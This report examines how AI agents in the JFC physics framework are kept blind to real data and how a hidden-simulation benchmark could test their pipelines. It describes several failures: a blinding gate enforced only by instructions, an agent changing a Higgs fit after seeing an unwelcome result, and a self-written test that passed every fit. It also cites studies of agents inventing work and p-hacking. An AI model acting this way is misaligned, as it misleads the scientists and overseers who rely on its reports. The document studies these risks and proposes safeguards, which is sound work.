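### The phases and the reviewers

JFC runs on Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets its Claude models write and run code. An orchestrator agent hands out the work but writes no analysis code. An executor agent does the physics, and others fix errors, trace problems to an earlier phase, write the analysis note and typeset it. Each of these agents starts with no memory of earlier tasks. They share information through documents and a running log.

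| Phase | What the agents do | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | Read similar published analyses, choose the cuts, decide what to hide | Four agents |
| 2. Exploration | Inspect the data files, rank the useful variables | The executor itself and the plot validator |
| 3. Processing | Apply the cuts, estimate and test the backgrounds | One reviewer and the plot validator |
| 4a. Expected results | Fit Asimov data, inject signals, write the first full analysis note | Five reviewers and the arbiter |
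| 4b. Partial unblinding | Run the analysis on 10% of the signal region | The same panel, then a person |
| 4c. Full unblinding | Run the analysis on all the data | The critical reviewer and the plot validator |
| 5. Documentation | Produce the final figures and note | Six reviewers and the arbiter |

The physics reviewer acts as a member of a CMS Analysis Review Committee. It receives the original prompt and the document under review, but not JFC's own rules or any earlier review, so it has to judge the analysis on the physics alone. The critical reviewer gets the rules, goes through them line by line, and has to list what a competing group would have that this analysis lacks. A constructive reviewer suggests improvements, and two more agents check the citations and the typeset pages.

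The plot validator checks code and numbers instead of images. It tests, for example, whether efficiencies lie between 0 and 1 and whether the event count ever rises from one row of a cutflow to the next. Some failures are automatic red flags, such as a fit that doesn't converge or a nuisance parameter with a pull beyond 3σ.

Reviewers sort their findings into blocking, important and minor. The arbiter, also an agent, reads all the reviews, settles disagreements and can add its own findings, but it is not allowed to downgrade a red flag. It then passes the phase, sends it back for changes or refers the problem to a person.

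These reviews caught errors. In the jet measurement, the first draft of the note claimed that the data excluded the standard simulations with high significance. The reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of uncertainties that affect many bins at once, and the final version omits it. But in the main runs the same model, Claude Opus, filled every role, so the reviewers may miss mistakes that the executor is prone to make.

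### From artificial data to all the data

In the first phase, the executor defines the signal region. Every agent works under a standing rule to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." Until the end of phase 4a, the fits use only Asimov data, and plots of the signal region either omit the data points or replace them with Asimov data.

In phase 4b, the executor runs the fit on a random 10% of the signal region. The purpose is to find gross problems, such as a background prediction that is far off. If the reviewers are satisfied, the orchestrator halts and gives a person a summary of the note, the main results from the 10% sample, the arbiter's verdict with any unresolved findings, and a checklist of seven criteria. The person can give one of three answers:

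- **APPROVE**: the agents run the analysis on all the data.
- **REQUEST_CHANGES**: the agents redo phase 4b with the person's comments, go through review again and come back for a new decision.
- **HALT**: everything stops, and the log records the reason. Work can resume only after the person has dealt with the problem.

The arbiter's verdict at the end of phase 4a is enough to let the agents open a 10% sample of the real data in the signal region, and a person decides only whether they can open the rest. Moreno and colleagues, however, describe the human gate as coming before anyone can examine real data in that region.

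A person who requests changes has also seen the 10% results, so those changes are no longer blind to that part of the data. JFC limits how much data is exposed by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which events the program picks, so that every repeat uses the same tenth. If each round drew a new random tenth, five rounds would expose about 41% of the signal region.

### The checklist beside what ATLAS and CMS reviewers asked for

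Criterion 1 in the table refers to closure tests, in which the analyst tests a method on a case where the answer is already known. For instance, the analyst may predict the background in a region without signal and compare the prediction with the actual count.

| JFC criterion | Closest request in the ATLAS and CMS reviews |
|---|---|
| 1. The background model passes closure tests in all validation regions | Sha's reviewers wanted the background curve compared with the sidebands; the CMS photon team measured the bias between two background models |
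| 2. The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable | Pull and ranking plots in the four-lepton search |
| 3. The expected results make physical sense | Reviewers of the four-lepton search questioned an improvement in the expected limits |
| 4. The fit recovers injected signals | The same test in the four-lepton search |
| 5. The 10% sample shows no unexpected problems | No direct equivalent; ATLAS partially unblinded its 2015 two-photon data to check the background |
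| 6. All agent reviews have ended in a pass | The four-lepton team had to answer every comment on its note before unblinding |
| 7. The note is ready for publication apart from the full results | Zhang's Editorial Board wanted the statistical appendix finished |

The list reproduces the general part of a collaboration's review well. Criterion 7 is stricter than anything in the ATLAS records, where the teams had internal notes before unblinding but were still changing them. It is also easy for agents to meet, since a program that writes a 50-page note in an afternoon loses little time by writing it early.

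The list leaves out the requests that depended on knowing the particular search. ATLAS reviewers asked whether the four-lepton subregions overlapped and what would happen if the new particle had a large width. They also asked for a cutflow that started from the raw number of simulated events. JFC's plot validator would accept a cutflow with half the files missing, because each row would still be smaller than the one before. A reviewer agent might ask about any of these, but none of the seven criteria requires it.

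Most of the criteria also have no numerical threshold, unlike the CMS photon team's bias limit of 0.2. An agent decides whether a result is "physically sensible" and marks the item as passed or failed. The human approver sees that mark and has to open the underlying files to find out how close the decision was.

No criterion asks whether the agents kept out of the signal region. The ATLAS list didn't ask this about people either.

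### Instructions instead of locks

JFC appears to protect the hidden data only by telling the agents not to look. Moreno and colleagues' passage on how JFC enforces blinding covers only the standing rule, the restriction to Asimov fits and the treatment of plots. They mention no file permissions, encryption or separate account that would prevent an agent from accessing the data, and they would very likely have mentioned such a safeguard if there were one.

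The public code fits this reading. The framework is available on the project's GitHub page, JFC-MIT, and Moreno and colleagues describe its contents as a methodology document, a set of conventions, agent profiles and prompts. The Aquila Consortium (2026) published a cosmology framework that seems to be an adaptation of JFC and likewise has "almost no executable analysis code" of its own. Its orchestrator also pauses after a partial result and waits for a person to approve the rest.

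That version has a configuration file that lists which folders an analysis may use. This limit can keep an agent out of somebody else's project, but it wouldn't hide a signal region. The CMS data for the Higgs analysis come in two files with 87 million events, and both files contain signal and control events. The agent needs the files to study its control regions, and it writes the few lines of selection code that separate the two kinds of event. To block access to the signal region, somebody would first have to make a copy of the data without it, much as the STAR experiment removed the identity of its nuclei before analysts got the data.

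The halt before full unblinding also relies on an instruction, because the orchestrator is an agent whose prompt forbids it to continue without authorisation.

Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context (all the text the model has to take into account at once). They give a harmless example, in which agents kept setting fixed font sizes in plots after being told not to. JFC reduces the risk by giving most tasks to a fresh agent with a short context. But the agent that has to stop at the gate is the orchestrator, which probably has the longest context because it has to follow the analysis through all its phases.

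The plot validator searches the code for wrong font sizes, which are also easy to detect, but none of its listed checks searches for a premature look at the signal region. The team reports no case of an agent looking early, though it describes no test that would have found one.

### What a tenth of the data gives away

How much the 10% sample reveals depends on the source of the uncertainty. In the simplest case, only random scatter matters. The statistical uncertainty is then inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so it is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large with a tenth of the data as with all of it.

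The full result is a weighted average of the tenth that the agents have seen and the rest:

full result = 0.1 × (result from the tenth) + 0.9 × (result from the rest).

The two parts contain different events, so their scatter is independent, and the correlation between the tenth and the full result is √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A correlation of 0 would mean that the tenth reveals nothing about the full result, and 1 would mean that it determines the full result exactly. The square of the correlation is 0.1, so the tenth explains 10% of the variance of the full result.

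In the search that expects 100 background events and 20 signal events, the one-tenth sample should contain 10 background events, plus two signal events if the particle exists. If the agents find 15 events, the sample has an excess of 1.6σ. But if the remaining data contain only background, the final count will be about 105, an excess of 0.5σ. An analyst who saw the 15 events would therefore know very little about the final result.

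The sample is also a weak test in a region that small. If the true background were 20% higher than predicted, the tenth would contain about 12 events instead of 10, too small a difference to notice. If the prediction were too low by a factor of two, the excess would be about 3σ. In a region with tens of thousands of events, the same check can reveal an error of a few percent.

If the agents adjust the analysis to suit the 10% sample, they somewhat distort the full result, because JFC uses those events again there. An adjustment that shifts the sample's result by one standard deviation shifts the full result by 0.32 of its own standard deviation, even if the other 90% is unaffected. JFC could avoid this by leaving the sample out of the final fit, which would make the statistical uncertainty only about 5% larger.

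All of this changes when systematic uncertainties dominate. If the simulation predicts too much background, it does so for the tenth and for the full dataset, and both results shift together. JFC's Higgs measurement is an example. Its uncertainty is ±0.23 from statistics and ±1.10 from systematic effects. For the tenth, the statistical part would grow to about ±0.73 and the systematic part would stay the same, for a total of about ±1.32. If the systematic errors are fully shared, the correlation with the full result is

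1.12 / 1.32 ≈ 0.85.

The ±0.23 may be too small, because Moreno and colleagues also give a statistical floor of 0.45 for this measurement. With that figure, the correlation is about 0.64. Either way, the 10% sample reveals far more of the final result than the simple calculation suggests. Someone who changes how a background is treated after seeing that sample is therefore, to a large extent, adjusting the final result.

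### A Higgs result that moved after unblinding

A Higgs boson can decay to two tau leptons, which are heavy relatives of the electron and decay almost at once. The JFC analysis used CMS data from 2012 and selected events in which one tau had produced a muon and the other a narrow spray of particles. Neutrinos carry away part of the energy, so the decay produces no narrow mass peak, and the far more common decay of a Z boson to two taus looks very similar. The executor trained a classifier, as the CMS photon team had done, and fitted the classifier's scores in three categories with 27,240 events in all.

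One of the backgrounds is pairs of top quarks, which nearly always produce jets from bottom quarks. The agent therefore rejected events with such a jet and used them as a control region. It measured the top-quark background there but didn't include the measurement in the fit. Instead, the fit used the rate predicted by simulation, with an uncertainty of ±35% that Moreno and colleagues call arbitrary.

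The first unblinded fit gave a signal strength of μ = 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then added the control region to the fit. To match the data there, the fit scaled the simulated top-quark background by 0.653 ± 0.078, and the measured signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13. The CMS collaboration had measured 1.01 ± 0.41 in the same kind of decay, using more data.

Moreno and colleagues present this as an agent finding and correcting its own mistake. They add that when a headline result depends on an assumed background, as it did here, a human reviewer should check that dependence.

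There are good reasons to accept the correction. A measurement with a 12% uncertainty is better than a guess with a 35% uncertainty, whatever μ turns out to be. The agent could have discovered this while blind, because it had access to the control region, and including that region should already have made a fit to Asimov data more precise. An ATLAS or CMS reviewer who learned that the team had measured a background and then ignored the measurement would surely have asked why.

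The agents also didn't force every result to agree with the literature. In the ALEPH data, they measured the width of the Z boson as 2.451 GeV, which is 3.4σ below the published value of 2.495 GeV. The note attributes the difference to an imperfect efficiency correction but leaves the number unchanged.

Even so, blinding exists to prevent this kind of change, which Moreno and colleagues say "moved the result onto the Standard Model". The first result was only about half a standard deviation below the predicted value of 1, so an analyst without a preference for 1 would have had no reason to look for an error. The agent could easily have known the preferred answer, because the prompt named two CMS publications on the same decay and the Standard Model predicts μ = 1.

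If the first fit had given 1.0, the same change might have moved the result to about 1.9, away from the prediction. The case for the change would have been just as strong, but the agent might not have looked for it. If the agent searches for mistakes only when a result looks wrong, its results will be biased even if every correction is right. The same happens when a physicist stops looking for bugs once the answer agrees with theory.

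The size of the shift is a little odd too. If the second fit differs from the first only in having better information about one background, the two results should typically differ by about

√(1.20² − 1.13²) ≈ 0.40.

They differ by 0.86, roughly twice as much, which would happen by chance about one time in 30. This is weak evidence because the uncertainties are rounded and the 35% was a guess, but it is a reason to check whether the agent changed anything else between the two fits.

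Moreno and colleagues report both values in their main text. JFC's agents also condensed the analysis into a letter in the style of a journal article, which makes the change harder to judge because it gives only 1.20 ± 1.13 and describes the control region as if it had always been part of the fit. Klein and Roodman would let a team correct a mistake after unblinding as long as the paper reports it, which the letter does not do.

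The letter does report an independent check, in which a second version of the fit, built with CMS's Combine software, gives nearly the same answer. That is good evidence against a coding error in the final fit, but the second version contains the same control region, so the check doesn't show when or why the agent added that region.

### Evidence that would settle it

The documents from before unblinding would be the most helpful evidence of whether the agent tuned the analysis. If the phase 1 strategy already committed the agent to using the top-quark control region in the fit, the agent had forgotten a step and later restored it. If the idea first appears after the 0.34, the case for tuning is stronger. JFC's log is supposed to record decisions and failed attempts, so it should also show what made the agent re-examine that background. It would be reassuring if the recorded reason was a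 strange nuisance parameter rather than a low signal strength.

Agents allow a more direct test that is impossible with people. A researcher could restore the analysis to its state just before full unblinding and give copies of the agent different artificial datasets, all with the same excess of simulated top-quark events. The first fit would give a μ well below 1 in some datasets and close to 1 or well above it in others. If the agent adds the control region equally often in every case, its decision doesn't depend on the result. If it adds the region in 80% of the runs with a low μ and 40% of those with a μ near 1, about 25 runs of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference.

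Without that evidence, the most plausible reading is that the mistake was real and that the unwelcome number may have prompted the search for it. The second value is the better estimate of μ, but readers should still see both values.

Human approval didn't catch the problem before unblinding. The first fit's ±1.20 is about what the full dataset should give, so a person had presumably already approved the unblinding with the 35% uncertainty still in place. The reviewer agents had also passed it. JFC raises a red flag only when a systematic variation exceeds 100%. CMS's datacard checker has a 10% limit and would probably have flagged this one, but the person would still have had to ask where the 35% came from.

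JFC also provides less review and guidance after the gate than before it. Phase 4c has only two reviewers, and its published description contains no rule about which parts of the analysis the agent may still change. A rule to save the first full result and report it beside any later one would have made the Higgs case much clearer.

### A broken test and three different answers

The Higgs analysis also had a faulty goodness-of-fit test, which the agent had written itself. It gave a p-value of about 0.99 for every fit, so every model looked nearly perfect. The agent eventually replaced it with the standard saturated test, which gave a p-value of 0.065 for the main fit. That is barely acceptable, since a correct model would fit this badly about one time in 15.

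The person at the gate receives a goodness-of-fit result for the 10% sample. Moreno and colleagues don't say when the agent repaired the test, so the person may have approved the unblinding on the basis of a meaningless p-value of 0.99. An attentive reviewer could have noticed the problem. When a model is correct, p-values from a working test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.99 or higher should turn up once in 100 fits, and twice in a row once in 10,000 pairs of independent fits. JFC's automatic check wouldn't have helped, because it flags fits that are far too bad but not fits that are too good.

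Moreno and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for the main run and gave the same prompt, framework and CMS data to two other models. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both gave a signal strength near or somewhat above 1. Claude Fable 5 gave a negative signal strength, which is still within about one standard deviation of the predicted value. The team ran each model only once and warns against reading the results as a comparison of the models. A second run of the same model might have differed just as much, since they found that one prompt can lead to markedly different strategies.

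The three results are all compatible with the theory, but that means less than it seems to. Three separate experiments with uncertainties this large would often differ this much by chance, but these runs analysed the same collisions and so share most of the random scatter. A large part of the difference must therefore come from the agents' choices. Like the ten versions of a selection in the earlier example, the results show how much room there is for someone to prefer one defensible answer to another.

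An earlier run on the same data used a single category of events and the visible mass of the two taus, and it gave μ = −5.67 ± 4.81. The prompt for the later run asked for several categories and a classifier. Any specialist would have suggested these improvements, but whoever wrote the prompt probably knew the earlier result.

JFC's approval step applies to one run at a time. A person who dislikes an unblinded result can start a new run the same evening, with agents that have never seen the data, and have another result to approve by the next morning. Moreno and colleagues disclosed their other runs, but the approval request doesn't require people to say how many runs there have been.

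## Testing an agent's analysis on hidden simulated data

The person who approves an unblinding in JFC mostly reads the agents' own account of their tests. Another option is to run the agents' code on data for which somebody else knows the right answer. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this for particle physics analyses. The team, which includes the physicists behind JFC, built it to compare AI models, but a collaboration could also require such a test before opening real data.

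Reading an agent's report is a poor substitute for rerunning its code. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

### From one public dataset to many sealed worlds

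The agent starts with a prompt, simulated events from a detector at its default settings, and a "public world", which is a simulated dataset in the format of real data. A contract lists the files the agent must deliver. The agent has up to 7.5 hours to deliver a pipeline, which is code that takes a dataset and returns a measurement with its uncertainty. It can look up published methods on the web while it works.

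The evaluators freeze the pipeline and run it on "sealed worlds", datasets that the agent never had. Each world has its own true values. For example, the Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 GeV in one and 140 GeV in another, and some worlds contain no Higgs boson. The detector also varies between a default version and twelve modified ones, which combine four changes to the momentum measurements with three changes to how efficiently the detector identifies particles.

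Suppose the detector in one sealed world measures muon momenta slightly too low. Physicists know the Z boson's mass very precisely, so a sound pipeline detects the error from the Z bosons in that world and corrects the muon momenta before it measures the Higgs boson. A pipeline that hard-codes the public world's correction will get the Higgs mass wrong.

The ATLAS four-lepton team also injected signals, but into artificial data drawn from its own background model. In HEP-Ex-Bench, other people make the data with CMS's full detector simulation and keep the exact form of the detector changes secret. The data are also better protected than under JFC's instruction not to look, because the agent doesn't have the files, and its pipeline runs on them without a network connection.

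### The penalty for one world

For each world, the evaluators calculate a penalty:

Δ = ln(σ / σ_ref) + (z² − 1) / 2, with z = (x − t) / σ.

Here x is the value the pipeline returns, σ is its stated uncertainty and t is the true value, so z is the error in units of σ. The uncertainty σ_ref comes from an expert reference analysis of the same world. The team wrote one such analysis for each task, following published CMS methods. A penalty of 0 means the pipeline did as well as the reference.

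Suppose the true mass is 115 GeV, σ_ref is 0.20 GeV, and the pipeline returns 115.30 ± 0.15 GeV. Then z = 2 and

Δ = ln(0.75) + (4 − 1) / 2 = −0.29 + 1.50 = 1.21.

With the same value and an uncertainty of ±0.30 GeV, z would be 1 and the penalty only 0.41. With ±0.60 GeV, the penalty would go back up to 0.72. The penalty is lowest when the stated uncertainty matches the actual size of the error, so overstating or understating the uncertainty doesn't lower a pipeline's average penalty.

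The evaluators average the penalties, add smaller penalties for the quality of the method, and convert the total, Δ, into a score of e^(−2Δ), which they report as a percentage of the reference's score. If a pipeline's uncertainties are accurate and its method is clean, a score of 50% means it is as precise as the reference would be with half the data.

### Why the test needs many worlds

A pipeline that always returns 125 GeV, the real Higgs mass, does very well in a world where the mass is 125 GeV, but if the mass is 115 GeV, a claim of 125.00 ± 0.20 GeV has a z of 50 and a penalty of about 1,250.

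Novák and colleagues studied seven kinds of bad analysis in a simplified simulation. With a single simulated world, a bad analysis outscored the reference analysis up to 35% of the time. This fell to about 3% or less with ten worlds and to under 0.5% with twenty.

Many worlds also expose a small bias that all the results share, because averaging shrinks the random scatter but not the bias. If every result in the Higgs mass task is too high by 0.5σ, the bias over its 40 worlds becomes

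0.5 × √40 ≈ 3.2

standard deviations of the average.

The score includes a term for shared bias, (z★² − 1) / (2N), where z★ is the combined error of all the worlds in units of its uncertainty. A shared bias makes z★² grow with the number of worlds, N, but dividing by N cancels that growth. A shared bias of 0.5σ adds about 0.125 to the penalty through this term, whether there are ten worlds or a thousand, and about 0.125 through the individual worlds. The pipeline would still score about 61%. Adding worlds makes the bias easier to detect without increasing the penalty, so someone deciding whether to open real data should look at z★ as well as the score.

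Even 40 worlds are too few to detect some biases that matter. The CMS photon team set its limit on bias at 0.2σ, and a bias of that size would show up at only 1.3σ over 40 worlds. Detecting it at 3σ would take 225 worlds. Sealed worlds are harder to produce than toy datasets, because each world needs fully simulated collisions, whereas CMS analysts can easily draw 1,000 toy datasets from a fitted model.

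### Checks on the method

The quality penalties cover problems a reviewer might ask about. For the Higgs measurements, the evaluators run their own goodness-of-fit test on the statistical model that the pipeline delivers, so an agent couldn't pass by using a faulty test of its own, like the one in JFC's Higgs analysis. The evaluators also refit the model and compare the result with what the pipeline reported.

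For the calibration tasks, the evaluators apply the pipeline's corrections to the simulation and check whether it then matches the hidden data. Other penalties are for missing systematic uncertainties and slow code. Each quality penalty has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, so that none counts more than the measurement itself.

### How the models did

Of the four tasks, one measures the Higgs boson's mass and signal strength, and another mainly measures its width. The other two are calibrations, one for electrons and muons and one for jets. The team tested eleven models with three prompts, ranging from a bare statement of the task to an expert's step-by-step plan, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 99 sessions per task.

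Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average, at 60% of the expert reference. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra reached 38% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 31%. No open-weight model exceeded 10%. On three of the tasks, no session matched the reference. Six sessions beat the reference on the jet calibration, all of them using Gemini 4 Argon.

Scores varied widely between sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the Higgs mass task three times with the same prompt and settings, and its scores ranged from 8% to 89%. Sessions at the maximum reasoning setting scored no higher than those at the default, though they cost $69 instead of $34. The expert plan didn't help the leading models either. A collaboration that used such a test would therefore have to approve a particular pipeline rather than a model, because a model's good result in one session is a poor guide to its result in the next.

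The agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. Physicists generally consider understatement the worse mistake, and the FAIR Universe competition penalised it more heavily (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*, 2024). Contestants measured the signal strength of Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons in simulated data, with a new true value in each trial. They had to give intervals that contained the true value 68.27% of the time. *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) reports that the intervals from the two best entries did so 66.8% and 67.0% of the time.

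Accurate uncertainties are therefore achievable, but those contestants had an easier job than the agents in HEP-Ex-Bench. The organisers gave them a ready-made table of events and a program that produced all six possible distortions of the data. The agents had to build the whole analysis, and their prompts did not specify which detector effects would vary.

### Pipelines that were wrong on purpose

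Novák and colleagues also submitted deliberately flawed pipelines to test the scoring. Most were copies of the expert reference with one thing changed.

| Flaw | Task | Score, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties three times too large | Higgs mass | 88% |
| Ignores part of the data | Higgs mass | 76% |
| Counts some failed particle identifications as successes | Electron and muon calibration | 69% |
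| Uncertainties too small | Higgs mass | 34% |
| No calibration of electrons and muons | Higgs mass | 4% |
| Crashes on more than half the worlds | Higgs mass | 1% |
| Returns a memorised value | Higgs mass | under 1% |

The last four results are reassuring, but the 88% is surprising. By the formula for one world, an otherwise perfect pipeline that triples its uncertainties should have an average penalty of

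ln(3) + (1/9 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.65,

and a score of about 27%.

This is probably because the evaluators refit the delivered model and take the uncertainty on the Higgs measurement from that fit, not from the pipeline's report. That uncertainty would be correct if the pipeline had tripled only the numbers in its report. The check that compares the report with the refit penalises a reported uncertainty only if it is too small. That leaves a minor check on the detector calibration, with a weight of 0.1. If the tripled uncertainties affect only that check, the score should be about e^(−2 × 0.1 × 0.65) ≈ 88%, as observed.

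This hardly matters for ranking AI models. It matters more for an approval, because physicists would read and publish the reported uncertainty.

### Setting a pass mark

No pass mark on the overall score would work well. The best agent session on the Higgs mass task scored 89%, one point above the pipeline with tripled uncertainties. A pass mark of 90% would reject all the flawed pipelines in the table, but also every agent session on that task. A pass mark of 60% would admit three of the flawed pipelines, including the one with fabricated identifications. That pipeline had large errors only in the corrections it had manipulated, so averaging over all the corrections hid them.

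Separate limits would work better, and astronomers have already used them. When a galaxy's gravity splits the light of a distant quasar into several images, a flicker can reach us in one image weeks before another. Dobler, Fassnacht and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Lens Time Delay Challenge*, invited teams to measure such delays in simulated data without knowing the true values. To enter the main stage, a team first had to pass a smaller test with four limits:

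- it had to give an answer for more than 30% of the cases;
- its average stated uncertainty had to be below 15%;
- its average bias had to be below 15%;
- the average of z² had to be between 0.5 and 2.

Thirteen teams took the entry test and seven passed. *Strong Lens Time Delay Challenge* (Liao, Treu and Marshall, 2014) reports that several methods in the main stage had both a bias and an average uncertainty below 3%. The six teams that failed the entry test didn't take part in the main stage, so nobody knows whether the test excluded the right teams.

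The limit on z² would catch misstated uncertainties, which HEP-Ex-Bench's score barely detects. On average, z² is 1 if the stated uncertainties are right, 0.11 if they are three times too large, and 9 if they are three times too small. With 40 worlds, the average for a sound analysis would fall between about 0.6 and 1.5 in 95% of tests. Evaluators could use those values as the limits, provided that they calculate z from the reported numbers. A second limit, requiring z★ to be between −2 and 2, would catch a shared bias of 0.5σ nearly nine times in ten.

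Neither limit needs an expert reference, which is a practical advantage because writing one for a new search means doing the whole analysis a second time. But an imprecise pipeline, such as one that ignores some of the data, would pass both limits if it reported its uncertainty accurately. It wouldn't produce a false discovery, though reviewers might reasonably want a better analysis before they let anyone unblind the data. CMS says it usually has a second team anyway, and that team's analysis could serve as the reference for precision.

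### Limiting the number of attempts

An agent that fails could try again the same day. A failed attempt on hidden simulated data reveals nothing about the real signal region, so retries do less harm here than in JFC's partial unblinding, where each round of changes follows a look at real data.

An agent that keeps submitting bad pipelines could eventually get one through by luck. In the simplified study, bad analyses beat the reference over ten worlds at most about 3% of the time. If an agent submits 20 pipelines, each with an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%. Over twenty worlds the rate was 0.5%, which lowers that chance to about 10%.

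Feedback makes this worse, because an agent can use it to tune a pipeline to the hidden worlds. One remedy is to give the agent very little feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let agents improve machine-learning models using a hidden dataset, and told them only whether each new model beat the previous best. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that received full scores.

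One-bit answers also limit how far an agent can overfit. In one setting, an agent may submit 50 models and improve on its best at most seven times, counting the first model as an improvement. The answers up to the seventh improvement can form only about 14 million different sequences, so there are only that many models the agent can end up with. With 5,000 hidden examples, this limit guarantees with 95% confidence that the final model's accuracy on the hidden data is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy.

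There are far fewer sealed worlds than that. The guaranteed margin scales as one over the square root of the number of examples. With 40 worlds, the margin on the fraction of worlds in which the stated interval contains the truth, for example, would be 53 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. A collaboration would do better to allow only a few attempts and generate new worlds for each one.

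Detailed feedback is riskier still. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of entries and using the feedback to combine them. When the feedback covered several criteria, the final entry ranked first on the reused test but not on fresh data in 95% of trials. When it gave only an overall score, this happened in 49%. The paper does not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary development, and a gate would receive far fewer submissions. Still, HEP-Ex-Bench can show which part of an analysis lost points and even which correction was wrong. This detail is useful while an agent is learning the task, but a gate should return only a pass or a fail.

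New worlds help only if they differ in ways the agent can't anticipate. Benato and colleagues found that contestants cut off their intervals at a signal strength of 3 because the competition never used a larger value. This narrowed the intervals but would be meaningless in a real measurement. The HEP-Ex-Bench worlds share 13 detector versions, so an agent with enough attempts might learn what to expect from those worlds too.

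Teams could repeat the entry test, but in the main stage Dobler and colleagues counted only each team's first submission as blind.

### Errors that the simulation doesn't contain

A sealed world can only test for problems that someone put into it. All the current worlds come from simulations of one experiment, CMS, under its 2016 conditions. They differ from the simulation given to the agent mainly in the detector response and the signal, although some worlds in the Higgs width task also vary a theoretical prediction for the background.

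The jet calibration shows how this can reward the wrong behaviour. In the six sessions that beat the expert reference, the jet energy scale corrections were about as accurate as the reference's, but the stated uncertainties were about half as large. Novák and colleagues explain that the reference's uncertainties mostly reflect its modelling choices and are larger than the differences between the worlds. Some of that uncertainty covers differences between real and simulated jets, which the worlds don't contain. A pipeline that leaves it out scores better on the sealed worlds but could give uncertainties that are too small on real data.

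The CMS photon measurement had a problem of this kind, because the simulation misdescribed the angle between the two jets. If evaluators had built sealed worlds from that simulation, the worlds would have contained the same mistake, and a pipeline that relied on the simulated angles could have passed easily. To test for that reliance, they would have needed some worlds with different angles, made with another event generator or by reweighting. Novák and colleagues propose using alternative generators in future worlds.

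More ambitious simulations can introduce errors. In a later astronomy challenge, teams used simulated images of quasars behind galaxies to measure how fast the universe is expanding. For the hardest stage, the organisers took the galaxies from detailed cosmological simulations. *Time Delay Lens Modelling Challenge* (Ding, Treu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers discovered after unblinding that these simulations weren't numerically precise enough to test the methods at the percent level. If analyses had needed to pass this test for approval, a good one might have failed because of a mistake in the test. Evaluators therefore need to check the simulations too, for example by confirming that a trusted analysis recovers the true values, as the expert references do in HEP-Ex-Bench.

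### What the test would have done for JFC's Higgs result

Sealed worlds would probably not have stopped JFC's agent from leaving its own measurement of the top-quark background out of the first fit. That background was 35% below the simulation, so even a world with that error built in would have been within the ±35% that the agent had assumed. The pipeline would have lost a few points for precision, scoring about (1.13 / 1.20)² ≈ 89%, because its uncertainty was 1.20, compared with 1.13 for the better fit. A reviewer who asked why the agent had ignored its own measurement would have found the problem more directly.

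Novák and colleagues propose the benchmark as a complement to a collaboration's own review. They treat a high score as a reason to trust a pipeline only in the conditions that the worlds cover. They leave the design of the worlds to human experts, who decide what varies, by how much, and what a correct analysis must deliver.

Freezing the pipeline might have helped more than scoring it. HEP-Ex-Bench uses only simulated data, but a collaboration could require the agent to run the code that passed the test, unchanged, on the real data. JFC's first result, 0.34 ± 1.20, would then have been the official output of the approved pipeline. The agent could still have proposed adding the control region, but that would have been a change to an approved analysis, requiring a new test and a record of both results.

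## What the gate assumes about whoever does the analysis

An approval gate for physicists is based on four assumptions: the analyst doesn't know the answer, won't look at the hidden data early, will complete only a few analyses of that data, and can't forget a result after seeing it. Any of these can be false for an agent. But these differences matter only if seeing a result can bias an agent's choices, which is what blinding prevents.

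### Do agents favour results they have seen?

Some do so very strongly. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data from a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on anything. The data covered 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after six and twelve months. Each agent could choose the outcome, subgroup and regression details, and was prompted for "one compelling, defensible finding".

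A single test planned in advance would give a p-value of 0.05 or less in one dataset out of 20. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value that low in 97 of 99 datasets. The share was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The individual tests were sound. The economists took programs Luna had written for trials of the same design and ran them on fresh data with no effect. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about what chance should produce. The false findings arose because Luna chose among the tests after seeing their results.

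The machine-learning equivalent of a signal region is the test set, which researchers are supposed to use only once, at the end. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out a machine-learning project from idea to paper. Over 200 trials, each system had to pick the most promising of five finished experiments. When the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, Agent Laboratory picked it 78.5% of the time and The AI Scientist v2 picked it 82% of the time. When Luo and colleagues reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else, those shares fell to 43.5% and 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 now picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, which it had never done before the reversal.

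Other experiments found a smaller effect. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared ordinary runs of two coding agents with runs in which they were instructed to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex. With 20 runs in each group, either change could be due to chance. The instruction had more effect on the verdicts that Claude Code drew from its estimates.

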